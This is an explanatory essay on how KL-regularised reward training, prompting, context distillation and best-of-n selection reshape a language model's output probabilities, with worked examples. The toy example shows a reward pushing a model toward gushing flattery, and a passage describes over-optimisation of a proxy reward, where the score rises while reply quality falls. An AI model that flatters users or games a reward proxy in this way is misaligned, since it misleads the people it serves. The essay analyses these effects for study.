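# How reward signals and fine-tuning shape what language models say

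## What a reward does to a model's probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well how existing documents continue. The models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude then go through further training, which produces much of what users notice about them, such as their politeness, refusals, bulleted lists and pet phrases. In much of this further training, a person or a program rates replies, and the training software changes the parameters so that highly rated replies become more probable.

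We can calculate exactly how much more probable a rewarded response becomes, at least in an idealised case. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra, and it makes much of the odd behaviour that reward training has produced in real models easier to understand.

### A distribution over texts

Models read and write text in tokens, units that may be a whole word or a fragment such as "learn" or "-ing". The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. In Llama 3, a model from Meta, it has about 128,000 entries, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything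 before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. One entry in the vocabulary marks the end of the text, so the probabilities of all replies, short and long, add up to 1. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible reply to a prompt, the text that comes before the reply. Changing the prompt changes this distribution but not the model's parameters.

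To write a reply, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end marker. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different replies. In these terms, a model's habit of flattering people is a high probability of flattering replies. The person running the model can set a temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely token.

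A base model has completed only the first and largest round of training, in which it learns to predict text. For Llama 3, that round covered more than 15 trillion tokens. Base models continue documents rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida, a string of dated events and the remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later rounds of training, gave two sentences about Bush and his terms of office. A base model can produce that kind of answer too, but as one of a great many possible continuations, and the later rounds made it the usual one.

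### Where the scores come from

Post-training is all the training done after the base model is built, and it normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies, written by people or by a stronger model, and the model learns to imitate the replies through the same next-token training used for the base model. Imitation is limited because the examples show what to write but don't mark anything as bad or second best.

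A reward signal is a number attached to an output, and training pushes the model toward outputs with higher numbers. Sometimes a program can supply the number, for instance by checking whether the answer to a sum is right. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so for much of what people want from a chat assistant, developers use comparisons between replies. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply offers a courteous apology with a space for the new deadline, and the other advises the student only to plead a lack of time. A human labeller prefers the courteous one.

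Developers use many thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r for a prompt and reply. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows if each labeller perceives the true scores plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever reply seems to score higher at that moment. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred reply beats rejected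 reply) over the data.

Lambert points out that only differences in score matter here, because adding ten points to every reply's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other replies.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the naive plan is to train the model for the highest average reward. Most developers who train on human preferences add a penalty for moving away from where the model started. Call the starting model, or reference model, p, and let q be any candidate for the trained model. For a given prompt the objective is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model:

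J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − beta × KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The sums run over all possible replies. The first term of J is the average reward of replies drawn from q. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far q lies from p. It is the average, over replies drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under q and its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of q and p matters, because the divergence is large when q puts a lot of probability where p put little. Beta sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each nat of divergence. At a beta of 0.5, moving one nat further from p lowers J unless it raises the average reward by at least half a point.

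Which q does best? Since r(y) equals beta × log exp(r(y)/beta), both terms fit into one sum:

J(q) = −beta × Σ q(y) log( q(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) ) )

The expression p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not generally sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all replies, and divide by it:

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Putting Z × t(y) in place of p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) turns the objective into

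J(q) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(q ‖ t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals t. So t is the only optimum. This t, called the tilted distribution, is the reference distribution with every probability multiplied by exp(reward / beta) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) derives the same result with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Fan also notes that the result is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

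The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with beta as the temperature and the reward as negative energy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and later work on reinforcement learning, and judges that people fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered these results independently". The formula is also the starting point for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In some papers, such as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), beta stands for what is 1/beta here, so a large value there means a strong reward.

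### Three replies to a poem

Suppose a user asks "What do you think of my poem?" and the reference model has three possible replies. It gives the blunt one a probability of 0.60, the balanced one 0.30 and the gushing one 0.10. A reward model trained on labellers' choices scores them 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those scores mean that labellers would pick the gushing reply over the balanced one 73% of the time and over the blunt one 88% of the time.

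At beta 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to about 2.15, and dividing by that sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Smaller values of beta push the same way, only harder:

| | Blunt | Balanced | Gushing | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
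| Optimum at beta 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at beta 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at beta 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Every row below the first uses the same reward. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model changes, and that shifts the output from a fairly even mix of responses to effusive responses to everybody.

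At beta 1, the tilted distribution is the optimum and scores 0.77 on the objective. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.50. Gushing every time earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30 nats, for a total of −0.30.

If we treat each reply as a single choice and set the temperature to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model becomes blunter because lowering the temperature favours replies that were already more likely. A reward can reverse the order of the three replies, but no positive temperature can change it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* therefore uses a separate parameter for each, one acting on the reference model and the other on the strength of the reward.

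### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as updating on evidence. In Bayes' rule, a person starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well that possibility accounts for new evidence, and rescales. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(reward / beta) is the multiplier based on the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

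In the paper's derivation, the evidence is a yes-or-no event, roughly "this text is a good one", which has probability exp(r) for a text with reward r. Rewards must be zero or below, so that this probability doesn't exceed 1. In the paper's example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the distribution over texts given that the text is inoffensive.

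The poem example can also be treated as filtering if we subtract two points from every reward, which doesn't change the result because the shift cancels in Z. Suppose a biased reader approves all gushing replies, 37% of balanced ones and 14% of blunt ones, which are exp(0), exp(−1) and exp(−2). If we draw a thousand replies from the reference model and keep those the reader approves, on average about 81 blunt, 110 balanced and 100 gushing replies remain. Their shares, 28%, 38% and 34%, match the optimum of reward training at beta 1.

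Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reinterpretation explains why the KL term is there. The penalty comes from the prior, without which an update makes no sense, though it is usually described as a patch that stops training from going wrong. They also question whether reinforcement learning is the right frame, since maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model, while at least one method that steers a model toward a target distribution without maximising reward gets comparable results. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applies the idea to the first round of training. Models that learned from the start to imitate internet text conditional on its alignment scores were better aligned than models trained with the other objectives in the comparison.

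"Evidence" is a loose term here, however. A reward model's output of 2 is not a new observation about the world, and the strength of the update depends on a beta that an engineer picks. Fan uses the more cautious terms "pseudo-likelihood" and "generalized Bayes". Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as beta. It also does not yet explain why, in early experiments, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

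### Small gaps, missing replies and collapse

Divide the formula for one reply by the formula for another and Z drops out:

t(a) / t(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / beta )

If two responses earn equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If their rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference. At beta 0.1, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a lead of a tenth of a point multiplies them by 2.7. Under Bradley-Terry, a lead of a tenth of a point means that labellers prefer the response in only 52 or 53 comparisons out of a hundred. Training on people's choices can therefore fill a model with a mannerism they only slightly prefer.

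Because the reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a reply with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real models never assign an exact zero, since the conversion from scores to probabilities always leaves something, but a tiny probability can have the same effect in training. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent reply a one-in-a-billion chance. At beta 0.1, a reward lead of about 2.1 points would in theory make it as likely as a reply that the reference model produces nearly every time. But reward training ordinarily learns from replies that the model itself draws, and a million draws for that prompt will almost certainly not include this one. Lambert accordingly stresses that learning from human feedback needs a strong starting model, and SFT is the usual way to get one.

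Without the KL term, the average reward is highest when all the probability sits on the best-scored reply, so the optimum for the poem is a model that gives the gushing reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimum would still be a model that always produces the same text, or some mix of the top-scoring texts if there is a tie. They cite losses of fluency and variety in systems for translation, summarisation, dialogue and code, among others. They think a full distribution is useful even in translation, where a single best output might seem enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because the model's most likely output is often poor.

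*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to the objective itself. The KL term only counteracts the collapse, and someone has to tune beta to make the term strong enough. The proposed remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

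### The target and the training

The tilted distribution is the target of training, but training only approximates it. Nobody can compute it for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible hundred-token sequences has 511 digits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the distribution on a small scale, without training, by sampling 8,192 replies to each prompt and reweighting them by the exponential of their reward.

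Training instead changes the parameters a little at a time. The last line of the derivation, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also sets out, measures its progress. The shortfall from the best possible value of the objective equals beta times the KL divergence from the current model to the target. For the untouched poem model at beta 1, the best possible value is 0.77 and the current value is 0.50, so the shortfall is 0.27.

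Several things can keep the shortfall above zero. There may be no parameter setting that yields the target exactly. Common algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective, as Fan notes. Some training runs have no explicit KL term, and developers rarely train until the model stops changing. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) still consider the formula a reasonable description of such runs, reasoning that a model that starts at the reference and stops training early usually ends up close to it. That is plausible, but being close to the reference does not determine the value of beta, and the training procedure could still favour some outputs in ways the formula does not capture.

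A model can also reach its target and still disappoint because the target was wrong. Developers train on a proxy for human preferences, never on the preferences themselves. Lambert writes that in over-optimisation, the score usually keeps climbing while the quality people care about peaks and then falls. Replies may, for instance, grow wordier and more confident without being more helpful. The proxy depends on the labellers' instructions, who the labellers are and how much they agree. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which pairs of labellers agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

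All of these choices are part of the reward's design. The claim to test on real models is that, with the starting model and beta held fixed, this design decides which outputs gain probability and which lose it. The reward alone doesn't determine which outputs a model favours, because the starting model also matters. If the poem model's reference probability for gushing is 0.001 instead of 0.10, with the difference moved to blunt and the same rewards and beta of 0.5, the optimum gushes 2% of the time instead of 66%. It would count against the claim if a reward that carried no information about the replies moved a model in a consistent direction, or if outputs that no part of the reward favoured gained probability.

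## Narrowing a base model with a prompt or an opening word

A prompt can substantially shift a model's output distribution without any further training. A base model that drifts off topic after a bare question may answer it properly if the prompt begins with three answered questions, because documents that begin with a series of questions and answers tend to continue in that format. If prompting alone can make a base model sound like an assistant, then fine-tuning accounts for less of that style.

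### A prompt as a reward

Write x for a question, y for a reply, and s for some text placed before the question. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | s, x) = p(y | x) × p(s | x, y) / p(s | x)

The fraction is how often s comes before this question when y follows, divided by how often s comes before the question overall. If the reward is the logarithm of that fraction and beta is 1, the formula is the tilted distribution again. Z is 1 because the probabilities on the left already sum to 1.

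The poem model gives blunt, balanced and gushing replies with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the heading "A kind teacher talks to beginners" is put before the question, and that this heading comes before 1 in 1,000 blunt replies, 3 in 1,000 balanced ones and 4 in 1,000 gushing ones, or 1.9 in 1,000 overall. Dividing each rate by the overall rate gives multipliers of 0.53, 1.58 and 2.11, so the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. Rewards of −0.64, 0.46 and 0.74 would produce the same shift. The prompt writer chooses the heading, but these rewards depend on what the model learned about kind teachers from its documents.

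An opening word is a simpler case. If software writes the first word of the reply, only replies that start with that word remain possible. Suppose a base model starts 1% of its replies with "Sure". Forcing that word makes each of those replies 100 times as likely and moves the distribution 4.6 nats, twice as far as making the poem model gush every time.

Fan applies the same reasoning to prompts that contain worked examples. In the ideal case, each example is evidence about which task is under way, and the prediction averages over the tasks that remain plausible. Real models only approximate this. For instance, the order of the examples can change their predictions, which wouldn't happen in the ideal case.

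### Counting the ways a reply can go on

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how narrow a model's output distribution is with what they call the branching factor. It builds on entropy, the average of −log p over everything the model might write. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely outcomes that would be just as uncertain, so a fair die gives 6. For replies of N tokens with total entropy H, the branching factor is

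B = exp(H / N)

or roughly the number of live options per token. A text would score about 1.2 if three tokens in four were forced and the fourth were a coin toss.

Yang and colleagues drew 50 replies per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and excluded the least likely tokens, which together held a tenth of the probability. The prompts included exam questions, news headlines, story plots and strings of random tokens. Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its tuned version. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion ways to begin a reply and the tuned model about six. Among the Llama models, post-training affected the branching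 factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

Some of the narrowing happens without post-training. The branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, even in base models and even after a prompt of random tokens. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's reply with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again. The words a model has already written act as a prompt for the rest. Post-training lowers the starting branching factor and makes the early fall steeper.

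Rewards cause only some of the narrowing that comes from post-training. SFT, which trains a model to imitate example replies, can narrow it a great deal before anyone scores its output. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on story writing for Olmo 2, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another published series, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, and then to 2.17 after either DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model.

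The measure counts tokens, not meanings, so a model that phrases one idea in many ways looks varied. The score also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the base Llama 3 70B and its tuned version scored almost the same, at 1.31 and 1.28.

The narrowing is also hard to undo by raising the sampling temperature. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. A higher temperature makes the model's favourite answer less likely, but much of the probability moves to nonsense because sensible and senseless tokens are mixed together among the lower-ranked options. They found this in 14 models.

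### Where base and tuned models part ways

Before work on the branching factor, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that post-training mostly selects a style. Lin and colleagues had a tuned model answer questions, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, using Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and second or third at another 14.5%. They called the remaining 7.8% "shifted".

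The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry", along with refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first. The models disagreed most in the opening tokens and less as the answer went on. Two other pairs of base and tuned models had similarly low shares of shifted tokens.

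I would not read 77.7% as the share of an assistant's behaviour that a base model already has.

The base model was given the tuned model's answer so far, including its polite opening, so the test does not show what the base model would have written alone. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens where the base model would probably have chosen differently, and one early difference can be enough to make it start inventing further questions. Ranks also hide differences in probability, since two models can rank the same word first when one gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.99.

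Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model toward words like "Sure", which already narrow the base model's probabilities for what follows. They tested this with the method from *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024). A base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then a small tuned model supplies one word and the base model continues. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the base model and the tuned Llama 3 8B as the helper. Most of the insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly on general assistant prompts and more slowly on exam questions. The helper is much smaller than the base model, so its knowledge can hardly explain the drop.

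The test does not isolate the effect of "Sure", though, because the helper can supply any word, and it adds words where the base model is least certain. Openings from news reports or recipes, inserted at the same places, might narrow the model just as much. The result is good evidence that a few early words can narrow a base model, but weaker evidence that an assistant's words have a special effect.

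### Three examples against full tuning

Lin and colleagues also wrote a prompt, URIAL, to test how well a base model could do without tuning. Its 671 words consist of a general description of an assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample answers respond warmly to the question, use numbered points where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety.

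With a bare template, Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90. Plain question-and-answer examples raised that to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, against 4.47 for the chat version. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. URIAL's scores may partly reflect grader bias, since its examples imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, though human judges agreed with the GPT-based verdicts in 87.8% of paired comparisons. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, also found that prompted Llama 2 and Mistral base models could give replies "strikingly similar" to those of the tuned versions.

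The result held up less well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a test with a question and a follow-up, each scored out of 10 by GPT-4:

| Model | First turn, prompted | First turn, tuned | Second turn, prompted | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
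| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues had tested the first two models, and on those the prompted version still scores higher on the first turn. Averaged over both turns, Llama 3 70B scores 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 with tuning, and GPT-4 scores 6.50 and 8.99. The prompted first-turn scores barely differ across models, while the tuned scores rise by about a point and a half. The gap seems to have opened mainly because post-training improved.

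Part of the prompt's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, the prompted model's quality fell, while the tuned model's stayed about the same. So a base model's most likely answer is often decent, but a prompt does less than tuning to keep its less likely answers decent.

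Zhao and colleagues altered the examples to test which features of them matter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 on the first turn with the correct examples and 6.83 with the answers alone. Pairing each question with the answer to another question of the same type lowered the score to 6.26, about the same as with no examples, and using answers to questions of a different type lowered it to 3.73. The style of the answers clearly matters, and so does whether their content is right.

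First-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, and second-turn scores fell as more single-turn examples were added. Examples with a follow-up question raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still about a point below the tuned model's 7.73. When there were few examples, SFT on the same single-turn examples did about as well as prompting on the first turn. SFT also improved second-turn scores, even though none of the examples had a second turn.

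An assistant's style is largely available in a base model, and a page or two of text in the prompt can bring it out. Prompting has a weaker effect than training, and the effect fades as the conversation continues or when sampling is more random. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures a related difference, using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform well on a task. A program of a few kilobytes can be enough to adapt a pre-trained model, but in some cases it takes megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte can be enough.

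Results from 2023 may also overstate what a prompt can do for current models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how closely base and post-trained models match people's behaviour in experiments. In the Qwen family, the average gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from a standardised effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If post-training now changes models more than it used to, a prompt has to change a base model's behaviour more to have the same effect.

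### Training the prompt into the model

Prompts also take up space and computing time with every request. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used a prompt of 14 invented conversations. It ran to 4,600 words, more than half of what their models could take in at once. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. Conditioning would lead us to expect this, because 14 conversations with a helpful, courteous speaker are evidence of how that speaker would behave in a new one.

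Askell and colleagues then trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method called context distillation. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes it with a teacher and a student that start out as the same model. The teacher gets the full prompt, and the student gets the question with little or none of it. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the quantity to minimise as an average over questions x:

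L(θ) = average of KL( p(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

Here p_θ is the student, with parameters θ. Its target is the base model's distribution tilted by the prompt, so the prompt plays the role that a reward model plays in preference training. Unlike in reward training, the target comes first in the divergence, which heavily penalises the student for leaving out replies that the teacher would give. Fan shows that ordinary SFT on replies drawn from such a target minimises the same divergence.

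Askell and colleagues found that this worked better than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Developers still use the method, and not only for assistants. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies it to a reward model, which writes assessments with an expert's written feedback in its prompt. The researchers discard any assessments that mention the feedback and train the reward model on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the performance gap, and the expert's comments alone worked as well as comments with scores.

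Distillation makes a prompt's effect permanent but does not improve on it. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that, in theory, the student can at best match the original model with the prompt in place. Askell and colleagues saw a similar limit in prompting itself, which may only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training documents. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but a model imitating an honest-seeming person might still falsely imply that it can book a flight.

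## Letting a trained judge choose among a model's replies

Another way to narrow a model's output without changing its parameters is to have it write several replies and let a second model, the judge, pick one. The judge is usually a reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies. If the number of replies is held fixed, any difference between two judges' results comes from the judges alone, so this method is a clean test of how much a reward's design affects the output.

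### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the model independently generates n replies to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring reply.

Take the poem model again, with a judge that gives blunt, balanced and gushing replies the same scores as before, 0, 1 and 2. With n = 4, the user sees a blunt reply only if all four draws are blunt, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The user sees a gushing reply if at least one of the four is gushing, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The remaining 0.53 goes to balanced replies. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for replies with distinct scores:

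P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

| | Blunt | Balanced | Gushing | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Tilted, beta 0.755 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.52 |
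| Best of 16 | under 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The third row is the optimum of reward training, with beta set so that it is as far from the reference model as best-of-4 is. Its average reward is slightly higher, as expected of an optimum, and it produces gushing replies more often. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the judge gave the gushing reply 1.01 instead of 2, best-of-4 would produce the same mix of replies, but the tilted distribution would multiply the probabilities of gushing and balanced replies by almost the same factor. Best-of-n also cannot make any reply more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model.

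To see how far best-of-n moves a model, rank all possible replies by score and let u be a reply's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all land below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation ignores the chance of drawing the same reply twice. The poem model has only three replies, so its true divergence is 0.52 nats for n = 4 and 1.62 for n = 16. For any n, it can't exceed 2.30 nats, the divergence if the model gushed every time.

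The formula is accurate when every possible reply is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long replies often meet that condition, but it fails when a tuned model keeps naming the same city when asked for a random one. Drawing more replies from that model gives the judge little to choose from.

The ranking also limits how often the chosen reply can beat an ordinary one. If a model independently generates n + 1 replies to the same prompt, each is equally likely to get the judge's highest score. The best of n replies therefore outscores a new reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

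### When choosing matches tilting

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by exp(reward / beta) / Z. For these to agree on every reply, u has to depend on the reward r in one particular way:

u = exp( (r − b) / (beta × (n − 1)) )

Here b is the highest reward any reply can get. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that no other pattern of distinct rewards gives an exact match. Most replies must score close to the maximum, with fewer and fewer at lower scores, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model to produce scores like that. An exact match also requires a continuous range of replies. Real vocabularies are finite, but the mismatch can be tiny. For d equally likely outputs with a suitable reward and n = 10, it is about 0.16/d²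 nats, or 0.00002 nats for a hundred outputs.

For long replies, the two distributions become similar under looser conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed this for replies whose tokens are independent, which no language model produces. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They assume that the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches of text, and that n grows exponentially with the length of the reply. Under these assumptions, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, shrinks to zero as replies get longer.

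These conditions are still demanding. Even a small divergence per token can add up over a long reply. If 0.1 nats per token is allowed, a 100-token reply would need about 22,000 draws. A judge's score for the tact of a condolence letter is also unlikely to be a sum of local scores. The theorem helps explain why best-of-n often performs about as well as ideal reward training, but it doesn't guarantee a match at the values of n that people use.

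### Scoring a half-written reply

Best-of-n discards n − 1 finished replies for every one it keeps. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead steer the reply as the model writes it. They train a separate model, the prefix scorer, to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply. Its target, V, is the average reward over all the ways the frozen model might finish that reply.

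Suppose the poem model starts every reply with "Well" or "Oh". It starts 20% of them with "Oh", and half of those are balanced and half gushing, so V after "Oh" is 1.5. The other 80% start with "Well", and three quarters of those are blunt and the rest balanced, so V after "Well" is 0.25. A good prefix scorer would return these values given only the first word.

Mudgal and colleagues train the prefix scorer in two ways. In one, adapted from an earlier system called FUDGE, the frozen model writes many complete replies and a reward model scores them. The prefix scorer then learns to predict each reply's final score from every earlier point in it. A single reply's score is a noisy estimate of the average, but the noise cancels over enough replies.

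The other method, CD-Q, trains the scorer to make consistent predictions. The value it predicts for an unfinished reply must equal the average value after one more token, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities for that token. At the end of the reply, the value must equal the actual reward. This training can use stored replies that the frozen model didn't write.

The simplest way to use the scorer is to reweight each token before drawing it:

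q(z | text so far) ∝ p(z | text so far) × exp( V(text so far, z) / beta )

This applies the tilted distribution one token at a time. At beta 1, it raises the probability of "Oh" from 0.20 to 0.47, and tilting whole replies would also give 0.47. The two methods don't always agree this closely, because V is a plain average of rewards, whereas tilting whole replies gives extra weight to an opening that usually leads to poor replies but occasionally leads to an excellent one.

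The scorer can also choose a reply block by block. The frozen model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats from there. The KL bound for one choice applies to each block, and the bounds add up. Choosing among 4 continuations in each of four blocks allows up to 2.5 nats, about as much as choosing among 34 complete replies.

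Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and plotted reward against KL divergence from the frozen model. A better method gets more reward at the same divergence. They compared the methods with best-of-n and with three ways of changing the weights: DPO, its variant IPO, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

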